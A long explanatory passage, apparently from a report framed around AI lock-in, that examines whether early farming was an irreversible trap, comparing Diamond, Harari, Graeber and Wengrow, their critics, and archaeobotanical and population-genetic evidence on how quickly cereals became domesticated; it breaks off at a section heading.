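# Was early farming a trap? Reversal and experiment in the first farming societies, and what they imply for AI lock-in

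## What is the claim that farming was a trap?

Farming began independently in several parts of the world, in the earliest cases more than 11,000 years ago. Before then everyone lived by foraging, which means hunting, fishing and gathering wild plants. Today only a few small groups still do. The trap narrative holds that people could not give farming up once they had adopted it, even where it made them worse off. It rivals an older view that the change was simple progress, in which people adopted farming because it was a better way to eat. Some writers argue that advanced AI could bring about lock-in, a state of the world that is very likely to last a very long time once it arrives. Early farming looks like a precedent for this.

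### The argument in Diamond and Harari

Jared Diamond's *The Worst Mistake in the History of the Human Race* (1987) is the best-known short statement of the idea. Diamond argued against what he called the progressivist view, that people took up farming because it yields more food for less work. He thought the change had left most people worse off, and asked "how we got trapped by it despite its pitfalls". As the last ice age ended, he wrote, forager populations slowly grew, and bands had to choose between limiting their growth and producing more food. Those that chose to produce more food could not foresee the costs, and they ate well until population growth caught up with the harvest. A planted field feeds far more people than a forest with scattered edible plants, and mothers who no longer had to carry a toddler from camp to camp could bear a child every two years instead of every four.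 Diamond puts forager densities at rarely more than one person per ten square miles, and farming densities at about a hundred times that. The farming bands outbred their foraging neighbours and then drove them off or killed them.

Diamond's essay explains the spread of farming as competition between groups, in which foragers lose their land to farmers rather than choosing to farm. He does not discuss a farming village that wants to return to foraging, so the essay leaves open whether farmers could have stopped.

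The historian Yuval Noah Harari supplies the missing step in *Sapiens*, where he describes people becoming farmers without deciding to. In his account, a band in the Middle East camps for four weeks to harvest wild wheat, a later generation stays for five, and eventually the camp becomes a permanent village. After about 9500 BC the villagers begin to sow, hoe and weed, and the more time they spend on wheat, the less they have for hunting and gathering. Food supplies rise, women have children at shorter intervals, and the larger population eats the surplus. Harari estimates that the oasis of Jericho supported about a hundred well-nourished foragers around 13,000 BC and a cramped, sicklier village of 1,000 around 8500 BC.

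Harari gives two reasons why the villagers did not stop farming. The change took generations, so nobody remembered living differently. And if ploughing had raised a village's population from 100 to 110, no ten people would have volunteered to starve so that the rest could return to the old life. "There was no going back," he concludes. "The trap snapped shut." He also keeps Diamond's point about competition. Once even one band in a region took up farming, its descendants would outnumber the foragers around them, who could then flee or take up farming themselves.

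Put together, the trap narrative runs like this:

1. People took up farming because they expected a gain, and at first they often got one.
2. The extra food and the settled life raised birth rates, and numbers grew until the gain was gone.
3. The larger population could not live by foraging on the same land.
4. So nobody could go back, however hard life had become.

The argument can most easily do without the claim that people expected to gain from farming. At Göbekli Tepe, in south-east Turkey, foragers raised carved stone pillars weighing up to seven tons around 9500 BC, about thirty kilometres from the hills where one kind of domesticated wheat originated. Harari suggests that people may have begun to grow wheat intensively to feed the builders of a temple, knowingly accepting a harder life. Population growth could still have prevented them from returning to foraging.

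The argument depends much more on the claim that the larger population could not live by foraging, which Harari supports with a thought experiment rather than evidence from an excavated village. His arithmetic works if all 110 villagers must stay on the same land and choose at one moment between farming and foraging. It does not cover villages where disease kills a fifth of the people, where younger families move away, or where people keep a few plots and get the rest of their food from the forest. In *The Dawn of Everything* (2021), the anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow argue that for thousands of years many societies grew food without coming to depend on farming.

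### Worse off, or unable to go back?

Diamond and Harari each make a welfare claim, that farming made life worse, and an irreversibility claim, that people could not undo it. Neither claim implies the other, because people can be unable to give up something that benefits them, and they can also stay with a way of life that makes them worse off when they are free to leave it.

Most of the evidence in Diamond's essay concerns welfare. At Dickson Mounds in Illinois, archaeologists excavated about 800 skeletons from before and after a community took up intensive maize farming around AD 1150. The farmers had nearly 50 per cent more of the enamel defects that indicate malnutrition, four times as much iron-deficiency anaemia and three times as many bone lesions from infection. George Armelagos, who studied the skeletons with colleagues, estimated that life expectancy at birth fell from about 26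 years before farming to about 19.

Wells and Stock (2020), in *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture*, say the dominant view in the field is that populations grew while living conditions worsened. Farming brought more calories but also more infection. To explain how both changes could happen together, they propose that bodies responded by putting more energy into immune defence and reproduction, and less into growth and upkeep. People who fight off disease may live longer in poorer condition, so more marks of illness on bones need not mean earlier death. Estimates of life expectancy also have a weakness, because a population with a higher birth rate buries more children even if each child's chance of survival stays the same.

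Spengler, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking consensus on the domestication concept*, distrust the whole picture of farming as a trap. They trace it to a 1966 conference, *Man the Hunter*, and to the anthropologist Marshall Sahlins, who portrayed foragers as the original affluent society and, in their view, exaggerated his data. The idea of farming as a Faustian bargain then became popular among archaeologists in the 1980s and 1990s, when Diamond wrote his essay.

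From here on, this report is only about whether farming was irreversible, which can be examined without settling whether it made early farmers worse off. Proof that they suffered would make it more puzzling that they kept farming, but it would not show that they could not stop.

### Four scales of reversal

Whether farming was reversible depends on who would have to reverse it, and over how long. A household can do it within a year by sowing less wheat and gathering more acorns, giving up one harvest and perhaps the seed for the next. A community does it when a whole village stops relying on its fields, as Harari's 110 villagers would have to do. Across a region, crops may disappear over centuries without anyone deciding to abandon them. Disease, bad weather or war may reduce the population until wild food is enough for those who remain.

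For humanity as a whole, reversal would mean the end of farming everywhere. Harari estimates that the world had 5–8 million foragers around 10,000 BC and 250 million farmers by the first century AD. If the earlier figure is close to the most that wild food can support, a worldwide return to foraging in the first century would have required the population to fall by about 97 per cent.

Whether farming was a trap has to be answered separately for a village, a region and humanity as a whole. Farming can be permanent for humanity even if village after village abandons it, provided that some farmers somewhere carry on and later spread again. Harari's remark that one band was enough fits this possibility better than it fits his picture of a trap closing on each village. Similarly, a region that gave up its crops for a thousand years doesn't prove that the whole world could have done so. The trap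 narrative is persuasive largely because the arithmetic is overwhelming for humanity as a whole, but it extends the same conclusion to the single village, where it is much less secure.

### Cultivation, domestication and agriculture

Testing the claim requires three terms that everyday speech tends to run together. Wheat illustrates them all.

Cultivation is the work of helping chosen plants grow, whether they are wild or domesticated. Someone who sows wild wheat near a camp, or keeps grazing animals away from a wild stand, is practicing cultivation. Domestication is genetic change that leaves a plant or animal dependent on people. A ripe ear of wild wheat shatters, breaking into segments that fall and seed themselves. In domesticated wheat, mutations keep the ear whole until somebody threshes it. According to *Evolution and origin of bread wheat*, a review of the crop's history, these mutations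 suited farmers and left wheat reliant on people to spread its seed. Agriculture is an economy that gets most of its food from domesticated plants and animals, so a village that grows a little domesticated wheat but lives mainly on gazelle, fish and nuts does not yet practice it.

The archaeologist David Harris arranged these conditions as stages. *Human-Plant Coevolution*, a modelling study, summarises them as the gathering of wild food, the cultivation of wild plants, and agriculture with domesticated plants. Real cases can depart from this sequence. Spengler and colleagues point out that people may cultivate a plant that never evolves domestication traits, and they argue that a plant may evolve these traits without cultivation.

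The distinction matters to the trap narrative because domestication makes the plant depend on people, whereas a trap requires people to depend on the plant. Harari's line that wheat domesticated us makes the two sound like one event, but people could have grown domesticated wheat for a long time before they depended on it.

### What the evidence can show

Charred grain can survive for thousands of years and shows archaeobotanists, who study ancient plant remains, which plants people used. The weed seeds mixed in with it help to show how those plants grew, because different weeds thrive in tilled and in undisturbed soil. In *Developmental plasticity under human management shaped cereal evolution prior to domestication*, Whitlam, Flohr and colleagues (2026) studied both grain and weed seeds from Sharara and el-Hemmeh, two early settlements in southern Jordan. Archaeologists had often taken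 large grains as a sign of tilled fields. At both sites some barley grains from before 8700 BC were of "domestic" size, yet the weeds suggested that people did not till the ground every year. The team also measured the proportions of carbon isotopes (carbon atoms of different mass) in the grains, which vary with how much water the plant received. Larger grains tended to come from wetter conditions, although at el-Hemmeh this accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in size. Large grains may therefore result more from wet conditions than from farming.

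The best evidence for domestication is the scar where a seed detaches. A segment of a shattering ear comes away cleanly and leaves a smooth scar, while threshing tears a tough ear apart and leaves a rough one. About 10 per cent of the scars in modern wild barley are also rough, so a single rough scar doesn't show that a crop was domesticated. Spengler and colleagues insist that domestication is a property of populations, so archaeologists must measure how common tough ears are across a whole assemblage. *When half is more than the whole*, a study of wheat domestication, warns against interpreting such percentages simplistically. At el-Hemmeh, barley and emmer, an early wheat, were still wild in form before 8700 BC, but the later settlement of about 7500–7000 BC had domesticated forms of both.

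Whether an economy was agricultural depends on how much of their food people got from crops. Grains and scars do not reveal this, and human bone is more informative. The body builds collagen, a protein in bone, from food, and millet and maize have a different carbon signature from wheat, rice and most wild plants of temperate regions. Gillis, Dal Corso and colleagues (2025) cite such measurements in *Unravelling domestication* as confirmation that people across East Asia had moved to a more grain-based diet by 5,000 years ago. The method is weaker for wheat, because carbon isotopes do not separate it well from wild plants with a similar signature.

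To follow a whole region over centuries, archaeologists use summed radiocarbon distributions. A radiocarbon date gives a range of possible years, some more probable than others. Researchers add up these probabilities across hundreds of samples and infer that more people were alive and leaving remains in periods when the total is high. If they include only dates from cereal grains, they get a rough curve of crop use. Such curves also rise for periods that archaeologists have excavated more or whose remains survive better, and irregularities in the conversion from radiocarbon years to calendar years can create false peaks and dips.

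If cereals do vanish from a region, the cause may be a reversal, in which farmers or their descendants give up all or part of farming, or a replacement, in which farmers disappear and people of other descent, who do not farm, take their place. Ancient DNA can help to tell which. In southern Sweden, farmers of the Funnel Beaker culture arrived about 6,000 years ago, and foragers of the Pitted Ware culture also lived there. Discover's *The genetic complexity of prehistoric Sweden* reports that the foragers seem to have left no genetic legacy among modern Swedes, though researchers can detect one in north-eastern Europe. It also reports that they may have been newcomers, so foragers in a farming region were not necessarily farmers who had given up farming.

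### Where and when farming began

Researchers have identified at least eleven regions where domestication began independently, according to *Let's go fishing*, a study of how small-scale societies get their food. These regions include southwest Asia, China, Mesoamerica, the Andes, sub-Saharan Africa, eastern North America and the area around New Guinea. The date given for the start of farming depends on whether "farming" means cultivation, domestication or agriculture.

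- About 23,000 years ago, foragers at Ohalo II, by the Sea of Galilee, used sickle blades and grinding stones, and may have cultivated wild wheat.
- Between 12,000 and 11,000 years ago, the first cereals with domesticated traits appeared. In southwest Asia, by Whitlam and colleagues' dates, ears that do not shatter became dominant only about 9,500 to 8,300 years ago.
- About 10,000 years ago, people in the American tropics were growing domesticated squash, the oldest domesticated plant there according to *Brazilian and Mexican experiences in the study of incipient domestication*.
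- About 9,000 years ago, people in Mexico began to domesticate maize from a wild grass, teosinte. The crop reached South America about 6,500 years ago, by the dates in *Advances in Genomics Approaches Shed Light on Crop Domestication*.
- By about 6,500 years ago in northern China two millets were evolving domestication traits, and rice followed in central China around 6,000 years ago, on the dating of Gillis and colleagues.
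- By the first century AD, Harari writes, the vast majority of people in most of the world were farmers.

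## What do Graeber and Wengrow say happened instead?

Wengrow is professor of comparative archaeology at University College London. He and Graeber wrote *The Dawn of Everything* over about ten years, with no deadline and no research grant, and agreed on a finished draft three weeks before Graeber died in 2020. In *A prolegomenon to some future history*, a 2022 email interview with Sideris, Wengrow says that he and Graeber wanted to ask better questions about the past, and that he is mystified by readers who take the book for a survey of world history.

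In chapters 6 and 7, on farming, Graeber and Wengrow argue against the kind of story Harari tells in *Sapiens*, where he takes the viewpoint of wheat and describes people clearing its stones, pulling its weeds and carrying its water. They think this repeats the Garden of Eden story, in which people who live comfortably reach for something better and end up condemned to toil. They also object that it leaves out the people who had to try out different soils and ways of harvesting and remember the results. They think these were mostly women, because gathering and processing plants is women's work in nearly every known society.

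### The argument in five steps

Graeber and Wengrow do not set their argument out formally, but it amounts to this:

1. People cultivated plants for a very long time before they depended on them.
2. They knew what farming would cost them, and kept it within limits.
3. Many kept a food supply so broad that a failed harvest was not a matter of life and death.
4. Some people who had farmed later gave up all or part of it.
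5. So planting a seed was not a point of no return.

The best supported of these claims is that people cultivated crops long before they depended on them. By Graeber and Wengrow's dating, people in the Middle East cultivated cereals for up to 3,000 years before the plants became fully domesticated. The gap between domesticating a crop and living on it matters more to the trap narrative. In Mexico, people had domesticated squash and maize by 7000 BC but did not make them staples for about another 5,000 years. In the woodlands of eastern North America, people were growing local seed crops by 3000 BC but committed to farming only around AD 1000.

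The archaeologist and historian Ian Morris (2022), in *Stop Making Sense*, finds the book's facts largely sound but rejects its date of 10,000 BC for the first cultivation of wild cereals. He traces that date to rye seeds from Abu Hureyra in northern Syria. A later start would shorten the delay in the Middle East but would not affect the American cases.

The claim that people knew the drawbacks of farming is an inference from how they farmed. Cereals need weeding, soil care, threshing and winnowing, all of which take time from hunting, craft work, travel and festivals. Many early villages in the lowlands of the Middle East stood beside springs, lakes or rivers, where people could scatter seed on the mud left by floods without tilling the soil themselves. Graeber and Wengrow conclude that these villagers farmed as little as they could while staying in places they valued for fishing, hunting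 or trade.

At most this shows that people avoided unnecessary work, not that they foresaw becoming dependent on farming. A villager could know that threshing was tedious without knowing that her descendants would be too numerous to live without it, and in Harari's account this unforeseen population growth trapped people in farming.

The claim about a broad food supply is a more direct reply to Harari's arithmetic. People who still hunt, fish and gather much of their food have kept the skills and know where to go, so a bad harvest or a decision to sow less need not ruin them. But Graeber and Wengrow also say that these mixed economies often supported large populations. If a population had grown to match the crops and wild food combined, losing the crops would still have left some people hungry. How far a village could cut back on crops depended on how close its population was to the most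 that its total food supply could support, and Graeber and Wengrow give no figures for this.

As examples of withdrawal from farming, Graeber and Wengrow cite central Europe, where the first farming population collapsed, and the American Southwest, where people grew less maize and beans over the 500 years or so before Europeans arrived. But a population collapse is different from a decision to stop farming. In the Southwest, they describe some people returning to foraging, but they also describe foragers from eastern California spreading as far as Utah and Wyoming and replacing farmers there, which would not be a reversal.

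Graeber and Wengrow's conclusion is narrower than the tone of their book suggests. They accept that over the long term our species has "become enslaved to its crops", and deny only that this enslavement began with the first planting or was bound to follow from it.

### Play farming and serious farming

At the end of chapter 6, Graeber and Wengrow describe the early cultivators of the Middle East as "trying farming on for size", and call this play farming. In chapter 7 they also call it the ecology of freedom. People living this way move freely in and out of farming. They raise crops and animals without giving too much of their lives to the work, and they eat widely enough that their survival does not depend on the harvest. Peasants are in the opposite condition, and the anthropologist Eric Wolf described them as "existentially involved in cultivation".

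The phrase comes from *The Ecology of Freedom* (1982) by Murray Bookchin, a pioneer of social ecology. Graeber and Wengrow set aside Bookchin's account of prehistory as decades out of date, but they keep his idea that how people treat the living world depends on how they treat one another.

They also say that play farming is what archaeologists call low-level food production, Bruce Smith's term for economies between foraging and agriculture. The two terms overlap, but Smith's describes only what people ate and how they got it, which archaeologists can work out at least roughly from plant remains and bones. Play farming also implies that people were free to stop farming. Evidence of a mixed diet at an excavated village does not establish that, because the villagers may have needed every source of food to get through the year.

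In *Resetting History's Dial?*, a long critique, the Stanford historian Scheidel (2022) objects to the word "play" because getting food day after day "must have been serious business no matter how it was obtained".

Graeber and Wengrow use "serious" for something more specific. Serious farmers raise fully domesticated species that can no longer reproduce without help, and they organise their lives around protecting and breeding them. The authors discuss three examples:

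- The Linear Pottery people, who settled central Europe from about 5500 BC, relied on a few cereals and pulses and on livestock.
- Herders in the Nile valley between 5000 and 4000 BC took up the crops and animals of the Middle East but made cereals a minor pursuit. They lived from their herds, along with fishing, hunting and gathering.
- The Lapita people, who spread from the region of Taiwan and the Philippines across the Pacific from about 1600 BC, dropped rice and millet on the way. They took up taro, yams and bananas, and kept pigs, dogs and chickens.

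All three groups moved mainly into land that few people were using. Graeber and Wengrow contrast them with the peoples of Amazonia, who in their account knew for thousands of years how to domesticate plants but never committed themselves to living on crops.

The contrast is less sharp than the two labels suggest. Lapita villagers ate fish, shellfish, turtles, wild birds and fruit bats as well as their crops, and the Nile herders also foraged for part of the year. Both were serious farmers with a broad diet. Only the Linear Pottery people combined serious farming with a narrow diet, and theirs was the population that collapsed. If diet and commitment to farming can vary separately, a broad diet protects people against a bad harvest but doesn't by itself make them free to give up farming.

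### How humanity got stuck

The word "freedom" connects the farming chapters to the question that runs through the book. Eurozine's *The use and uselessness of agricultural revolutions* phrases that question as how humans became so stuck in hierarchical states when early farming societies had tried many kinds of political organisation. In the interview with Sideris, Wengrow lists three basic freedoms: to move away, to disobey arbitrary commands, and to imagine a different social order and put it into effect. Graeber and Wengrow think that people once took such freedoms for granted and later lost them.

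They illustrate the last of these with peoples of the North American plains in the nineteenth century. For most of the year the Cheyenne and the Crow lived in small bands without chiefs. Each autumn they gathered to hunt bison, appointed chiefs and gave them a police force, which could whip anyone who hunted secretly and destroy their property. The chiefs lost their authority when the season ended. Graeber and Wengrow argue that people who did this every year knew from experience that they could organise society in more than one way.

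Being stuck in this sense is a political condition, and Graeber and Wengrow deny that farming caused it. Farmers in Russia, Scotland, Palestine and many other places held land in common and periodically redistributed the plots, in some places by lottery. On this view, a society could depend completely on wheat and still have no landlords or kings.

Dependence on crops does affect people's freedom to move away, because that freedom is of little use if they cannot find food where they go. Scheidel similarly argues that foragers' flexibility depended on being able to live on wild food and move around. Graeber and Wengrow do not examine how far it depended on those conditions.

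### Schismogenesis and the foragers of California

Graeber and Wengrow use schismogenesis, the process by which neighbouring societies define themselves against each other, to explain why people who could have farmed did not. Athens and Sparta are the classic case. The Athenians were seafaring, commercial and democratic, while the Spartans were land-based, frugal and oligarchic, and each saw the other as an example of how not to live.

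Graeber and Wengrow extend this to technology using the work of the French anthropologist Marcel Mauss, who wrote on the subject between 1910 and 1930. Mauss believed that people in the past travelled a great deal and knew what their neighbours had, so he tried to explain why useful things often failed to spread. He noted that Athabascans in Alaska would not adopt the Inuit kayak, although it suited the waters better than their own boats, and that the Inuit would not adopt Athabascan snowshoes. He concluded that societies define themselves more by what they refuse to borrow than by what they accept.

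Graeber and Wengrow argue that if foragers knew about crops and could have grown them, the absence of crops is evidence that they chose not to. California is their main example. Its people lived by foraging until the colonial period, although maize had reached the neighbouring Southwest about 4,000 years ago. They were in contact with farmers, whose products occasionally turn up at Californian sites. Many Californians also planted tobacco, so they knew how to grow things.

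Diamond, in his later book *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), lists California among the suitable places that farming failed to "reach", along with Australia and the South African Cape. Graeber and Wengrow answer that farming reached California as soon as it reached anywhere else in North America, and that people there turned it down. They call the Californians "anti-agricultural" rather than pre-agricultural. Both wordings assume part of the answer, since "reach" implies that farming spreads unless a barrier stops it, and "turned it down" implies that people considered it first.

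Most researchers explain the absence of maize by arguing that acorns and pine nuts were a more efficient source of food. Graeber and Wengrow accept that this was generally true, but they doubt that it was true everywhere. The Pacific coast runs for thousands of miles through many different environments, and they find it hard to believe that nobody there would have gained from growing maize, beans or squash.

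It is a fair point, though two facts in the book weaken it. The foragers of California and the coast to the north lived at higher densities than the maize farmers of the nearby Southwest, so they had little obvious reason to take up farming. And the ethnographer Alfred Kroeber, whom Graeber and Wengrow quote in a note, reported that farming had reached one edge of California, along the Colorado River. That area is a floodplain in a desert, where we would expect to find farming if efficiency explained who adopted it.

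Graeber and Wengrow work schismogenesis out in most detail for slavery rather than crops. North of the Klamath River, hereditary nobles raided their neighbours for captives, and slaves may have made up a quarter of the population. South of it, slavery was rare or absent. The authors find one custom after another that seems to turn the northern way of life upside down:

- Northern nobles would never be seen carrying wood, because slaves did that. Among the Yurok and their neighbours in north-west California, men gathered wood for the sweat lodge as a religious duty.
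- Northern nobles gave feasts of grease and fish to crush their rivals. Wealthy Yurok men ate little and valued a slim body.
- Northerners went to war to take captives. The Yurok made the victors pay compensation for everyone they killed.

These customs had stories to go with them. The Chetco, who lived between the two regions, told of ancestors who enslaved a gentler people and grew so fat and lazy that their captives packed up and left. Evidence like this makes it plausible that people in the area had thought about slavery and argued over it.

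People on both sides of the Klamath were foragers, so a contrast between them cannot explain why neither grew staple crops. To explain that, Graeber and Wengrow would need similar inversions between the Californians and the maize farmers of the Southwest, or a story about the dangers of planting, and they offer nothing comparable. *Reframing Historical Rhymes from the Dawn of Everything* (Feinman 2022) criticizes schismogenesis more broadly, calling it "paleopsychology" and saying that Graeber and Wengrow leave largely unexplained how it worked and on what scale.

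### Choice or constraint?

To contradict Harari, Graeber and Wengrow need examples of communities that chose to stop farming when they could have continued, or chose not to farm more when they could have. If drought or disease empties a village and the survivors go back to gathering, farming has also been reversed, but a defender of the trap narrative can easily accept this.

Archaeologists could look for neighbours who had the same land, climate and knowledge of crops but lived differently. They could also check when people abandoned their fields. If they did so during a run of good years, while the population was not shrinking, that would suggest a decision. Abandonment during a drought would not, but neither test is decisive, since people also make decisions during droughts.

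Another approach, which behavioural ecologists call optimal foraging theory, is to work out which foods would have given people the most nourishment for their effort and compare that with what they ate. Graeber and Wengrow apply it to California, where salmon were plentiful and more nourishing than acorns, which people had to grind and soak to remove the toxins. Yet most Californians relied more on acorns. The ecologists argue that dried fish attracts raiders because it is ready to eat, while raw acorns are hardly worth stealing. Graeber and Wengrow reply that raiders on this coast came to capture people, not to steal food.

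Whoever is right, people's values are hard to infer from their diet. A diet that does not maximise calories proves only that people cared about something besides calories, and that could have been their values or their safety.

Morris raises the same problem about seasonal politics. The Shoshone of the Great Basin lived in family groups for most of the year and put "rabbit bosses" in charge of large communal hunts. He attributes both arrangements to the food supply, because the dry land usually fed only small groups and a rabbit drive needed many people and someone to direct them. Graeber and Wengrow would see people moving knowingly between two kinds of society. Both descriptions could be true, and we can't tell from the behaviour alone whether the food supply or deliberate choice mattered more.

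Graeber and Wengrow acknowledge that nobody can really know how much difference human agency makes, because history happens only once. They call the choice of how much weight to give freedom over determinism "largely a matter of taste". Because their book is about freedom, they give it more weight than usual.

Scheidel regards this as giving up on the real task, which is to estimate the balance as well as possible, for instance by coding data from many societies and testing which factors go with which outcomes. He also accuses them of playing down environment and technology because such explanations "presume that we are already, effectively, stuck". That is a little unfair, since they aim the remark at the most mechanical explanations, cultural as well as environmental, and grant in the same passage that environment and technology often make a huge difference. But his main objection stands,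 because if the setting of the dial is a matter of taste, the Californian evidence cannot support it.

### A straw man?

Scheidel agrees that farming developed slowly, that foragers and farmers overlapped and that reversals occurred. He calls all of this "true and important" but disputes that it corrects anybody in the field. Graeber and Wengrow write that most scholars assume farming was about feeding growing populations from the beginning, and Scheidel calls this "simply untrue".

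Since the 2000s, Morris writes, researchers have moved away from the idea that domestication began in a few core regions of the Near East and spread steadily outward, and most experts now think it was slow, scattered and regularly reversed. He thinks the relevant parts of *Guns, Germs, and Steel* could be updated without much work. Quillette's *The Dawn of Everything and the Politics of Human Prehistory* (2022) more bluntly calls Graeber and Wengrow's book "a long rant against a straw man".

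The book's notes support the critics here. Its evidence for slow domestication comes largely from specialists such as the archaeobotanist Dorian Fuller, and its technical term for the middle ground comes from an article that Smith published in 2001. Graeber and Wengrow themselves write that most general histories assume that planting crops commits people to inequality, yet almost nobody would defend the idea if pressed, "because it's an obvious straw man".

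In an exchange with the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah in The New York Review of Books, Wengrow says *The Dawn of Everything* argues against a story Rousseau told in 1754, in which people lost some of their freedom with each advance, including farming. He calls the story familiar but at odds with modern archaeology.

This defence is reasonable as far as popular history goes, since Diamond and Harari are very widely read and both describe farming as a trap. But neither says that planting a single seed was enough to trap people. Harari's trap closes only once the population has grown, so evidence that people cultivated crops for a long time without depending on them does not by itself refute him. Graeber and Wengrow go beyond what specialists had already agreed by treating the long delay as mostly deliberate, but the critics object that the evidence for this is thin.

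## Why did crops take so long to be domesticated?

Graeber and Wengrow claim that early cultivators deliberately limited their farming, and much of their case rests on two figures. Experiments with wild wheat suggest that simple harvesting could have domesticated it in 20 to 200 years, but plant remains from southwest Asia show that the change took about 3,000 years. The gap suggests that people may have been holding back, but only if nothing else would have slowed domestication. That depends on how cereals evolve when people harvest and sow them.

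### How harvesting changes a cereal

As an ear of wild cereal ripens, it shatters from the top down into spikelets, the small units that enclose the grain. Their barbs and arrowhead shape help them work into the soil, where birds, rodents and ants are less likely to find them. In barley, damage to either of two genes at one place in the genome is enough to keep the ear whole, according to Hebelstrup, Azariadis and colleagues (2023), in *Prehistoric Plant Exploitation and Domestication*. A plant with either mutation does badly in the wild because its grain stays on the stalk, where birds can eat it.

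Cutting the stand with a sickle reverses this. When people reap a partly ripe crop, the jolting shakes the ripest spikelets off ordinary plants, while the tough ears stay intact. The harvested grain therefore contains a larger share from tough-eared plants than the field did. If people sow some of it, the next crop starts with that larger share, and the share rises again each year even if nobody notices the tough ears or wants them.

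Hillman and Davies, in *Proporcions de domesticacio mesurables en blats i ordis silvestres en conreus primitius*, the 1991 Catalan version of a study they had published in English in 1990, showed how much depends on the method of harvesting:

- Reaping with a sickle, or pulling plants up by the roots, favours tough ears if the crop is partly ripe.
- Doing either while the whole crop is green has no effect, because no ears have begun to break up.
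- Beating ripe ears over a basket favours the wild form, since loose spikelets fall in and tough ears stay in the field. Most recorded foragers who ate wild grass seed preferred this method, which yields the most grain for an hour's work.
- Gathering fallen spikelets from the ground must also favour the wild form, because tough ears do not drop theirs.

The speed of domestication also depends on where people sow. A reaped field reseeds itself with spikelets that fell during the harvest, nearly all from shattering plants, and these can far outnumber the few grains from tough-eared plants that people sow there. Domestication is fastest if people sow new ground every year with seed from the previous year's new field. Hillman and Davies therefore allowed for what they called non-domestication cultivation, in which a village keeps sowing wild cereals and the plants never become domesticated.

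### Where the 20 to 200 years come from

In 1974 Hillman and Davies marked out square-metre plots in dense stands of wild einkorn, an early wheat, at two places in Turkey. They harvested the plots in different ways and counted the spikelets they collected and the ones that fell. Cutting with sickles and uprooting each recovered a little over 40 per cent of the spikelets. Tough-eared mutants, whose ears don't shatter, were too rare to test, so Hillman and Davies used a domesticated wheat instead, and both methods recovered nearly all of its grain. Seed from a shattering plant was thus only about 40 per cent as likely to reach the next sowing as seed from a tough-eared one.

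Hillman and Davies put this figure into a computer simulation that began with the mutation at one in a million. Tough ears took over the crop in about 20 generations, or 20 years for an annual plant. Hillman and Davies thought people would probably have cut the crop greener than they themselves had, to save grain, and so would have lost less of it. When shattering plants had a handicap of only 10 per cent, the takeover took nearly 200 years.

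Waiting for the first tough-eared mutant would have added little to the time domestication took. Hillman and Davies estimated that a family of five, getting a quarter of its calories from grain, would have sown between 0.3 and 3 hectares. At that scale, such a mutant should appear within about five years, and even on a tenth of a hectare it should take only 10 to 20.

The field measurements are weaker evidence than their influence suggests. Hillman and Davies called them preliminary, admitted that the trials were poorly designed for statistical analysis, and used a metal sickle. They tried to repeat the work in Cardiff with flint blades. In the first year, the summer was so wet that the wild ears did not shatter under any harvesting method. In the second, they sowed too late and the wild plants produced no ears.

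An accident in southern France gives the fast estimate some independent support. The archaeobotanist George Willcox grew wild einkorn there for 19 years, and a few non-shattering plants contaminated one of the fields. Willcox (2024) reports that these plants became dominant in less than ten years.

### What the sites contain

*Geographic mosaics and changing rates of cereal domestication* (Allaby, Stevens and colleagues, 2017) compiles counts of shattering and non-shattering remains of four cereals from early sites.

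- Barley in southwest Asia was almost entirely shattering before 9500 BC. At a few sites non-shattering ears reach 30 per cent between 9000 and 8500 BC, and some sites after 7400 BC have nothing else.
- Emmer was about 26 per cent non-shattering at sites in the southern Levant, the lands around the Jordan valley, up to 8300 BC. The emmer evidence for all sites and periods comes to only 672 identifiable pieces.
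- Einkorn was about 22 per cent non-shattering at Tell Qaramel in Syria before 10,000 BC, though the remains could be up to 1,000 years younger. At the later sites of Jerf el Ahmar and Dja'de it appears to be entirely shattering.
- Rice on the lower Yangtze went from under 15 per cent non-shattering around 5700 BC to 47 per cent a thousand years later. The process ended between about 4000 and 3500 BC.

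No known site spans the whole process of domestication, so the slow curve combines data from different villages, whose people may have harvested differently. But one village does fit the curve. At Tianluoshan, on the lower Yangtze, the share of non-shattering rice rose gradually over 300 to 400 years of occupation.

A mixture of scars may also have causes other than a crop still evolving. *When half is more than the whole* argues from the wild wheat genome that one plant can produce both shattering and non-shattering spikelets, which would make their proportions useless for measuring slow selection. Willcox adds that villagers may have brought home both a domesticated crop and a wild harvest and burned the waste together. Threshing also damages many wheat scars, and smooth ones may be easier to recognise among those that remain.

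These objections are stronger against evidence from a single pit than against the whole record. If mixed waste or two-sided plants explained everything, the percentages should vary without a trend, but in barley, the best documented of the southwest Asian cereals, they rise from near zero to 100. The objections do make it uncertain how long the rise took, particularly for the two wheats.

### The arithmetic

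A simple model converts these durations into strengths of selection. Suppose that tough-eared plants make up a share *p* of the crop, and that each contributes 1 + *s* seeds to the next sowing for every one that a shattering plant contributes. The ratio of tough-eared to shattering plants, *p*/(1 − *p*), then grows by a factor of 1 + *s* in each generation. Taking logarithms turns the repeated multiplication into addition:

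logit(*p_t*) = logit(*p_0*) + *t* ln(1 + *s*)

Here logit(*p*) means ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), *p_0* is the starting share and *t* is the number of generations. A share of one plant in a million has a logit of −13.8, and a share of 99 per cent has a logit of 4.6. Dividing the difference, 18.4, by ln(1 + *s*) gives the number of generations needed.

| Value of *s* | Handicap of shattering plants | Generations from one in a million to 99% |
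|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (field trials of Hillman and Davies) | 60% | 20 |
| 0.85 | 46% | 30 |
| 0.096 | 9% | 200 |
| 0.006 | 0.6% | 3,000 |
| 0.005 (near the top of the estimates by Allaby and colleagues) | 0.5% | 3,700 |
| 0.001 (near the bottom of their estimates) | 0.1% | 18,400 |

The formula assumes that *s* is constant, that chance plays no part, that all seed comes from the previous harvest, and that every plant fertilises itself and breeds true. The last assumption is safe for wheat and barley, which fertilise themselves about 99 per cent of the time. With full self-fertilisation and a handicap of 10 per cent, tough ears took 180 generations to spread in Hillman and Davies's simulation, and the formula gives 175. When the simulated plants crossed freely, tough ears failed to spread even in 8,000 generations. The trait is recessive, so a plant shows it only if it inherits the mutation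 from both parents, which almost never happens while the mutation is rare.

Allaby and colleagues instead estimated *s* by linking older sites to younger ones that could plausibly have inherited their crops, then calculating the strength of selection needed to explain the change in the percentage between them. For barley, *s* rose from under 0.002 to over 0.003 during the ninth millennium BC, with values above 0.005 in the northern Levant. For rice, it peaked at about 0.0033 around 4750 BC.

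Most of these values are lower than the 0.006 in the table because the excavated record covers only the later part of the curve. Half of the 18.4 comes before tough ears reach 1 per cent, and an excavator would take the crop for wild until then. If the 3,000 years cover only the rise from 10 to 99 per cent, *s* is about 0.002. Either way, selection in prehistoric fields was hundreds of times weaker than in the Turkish plots.

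### Why was selection so weak?

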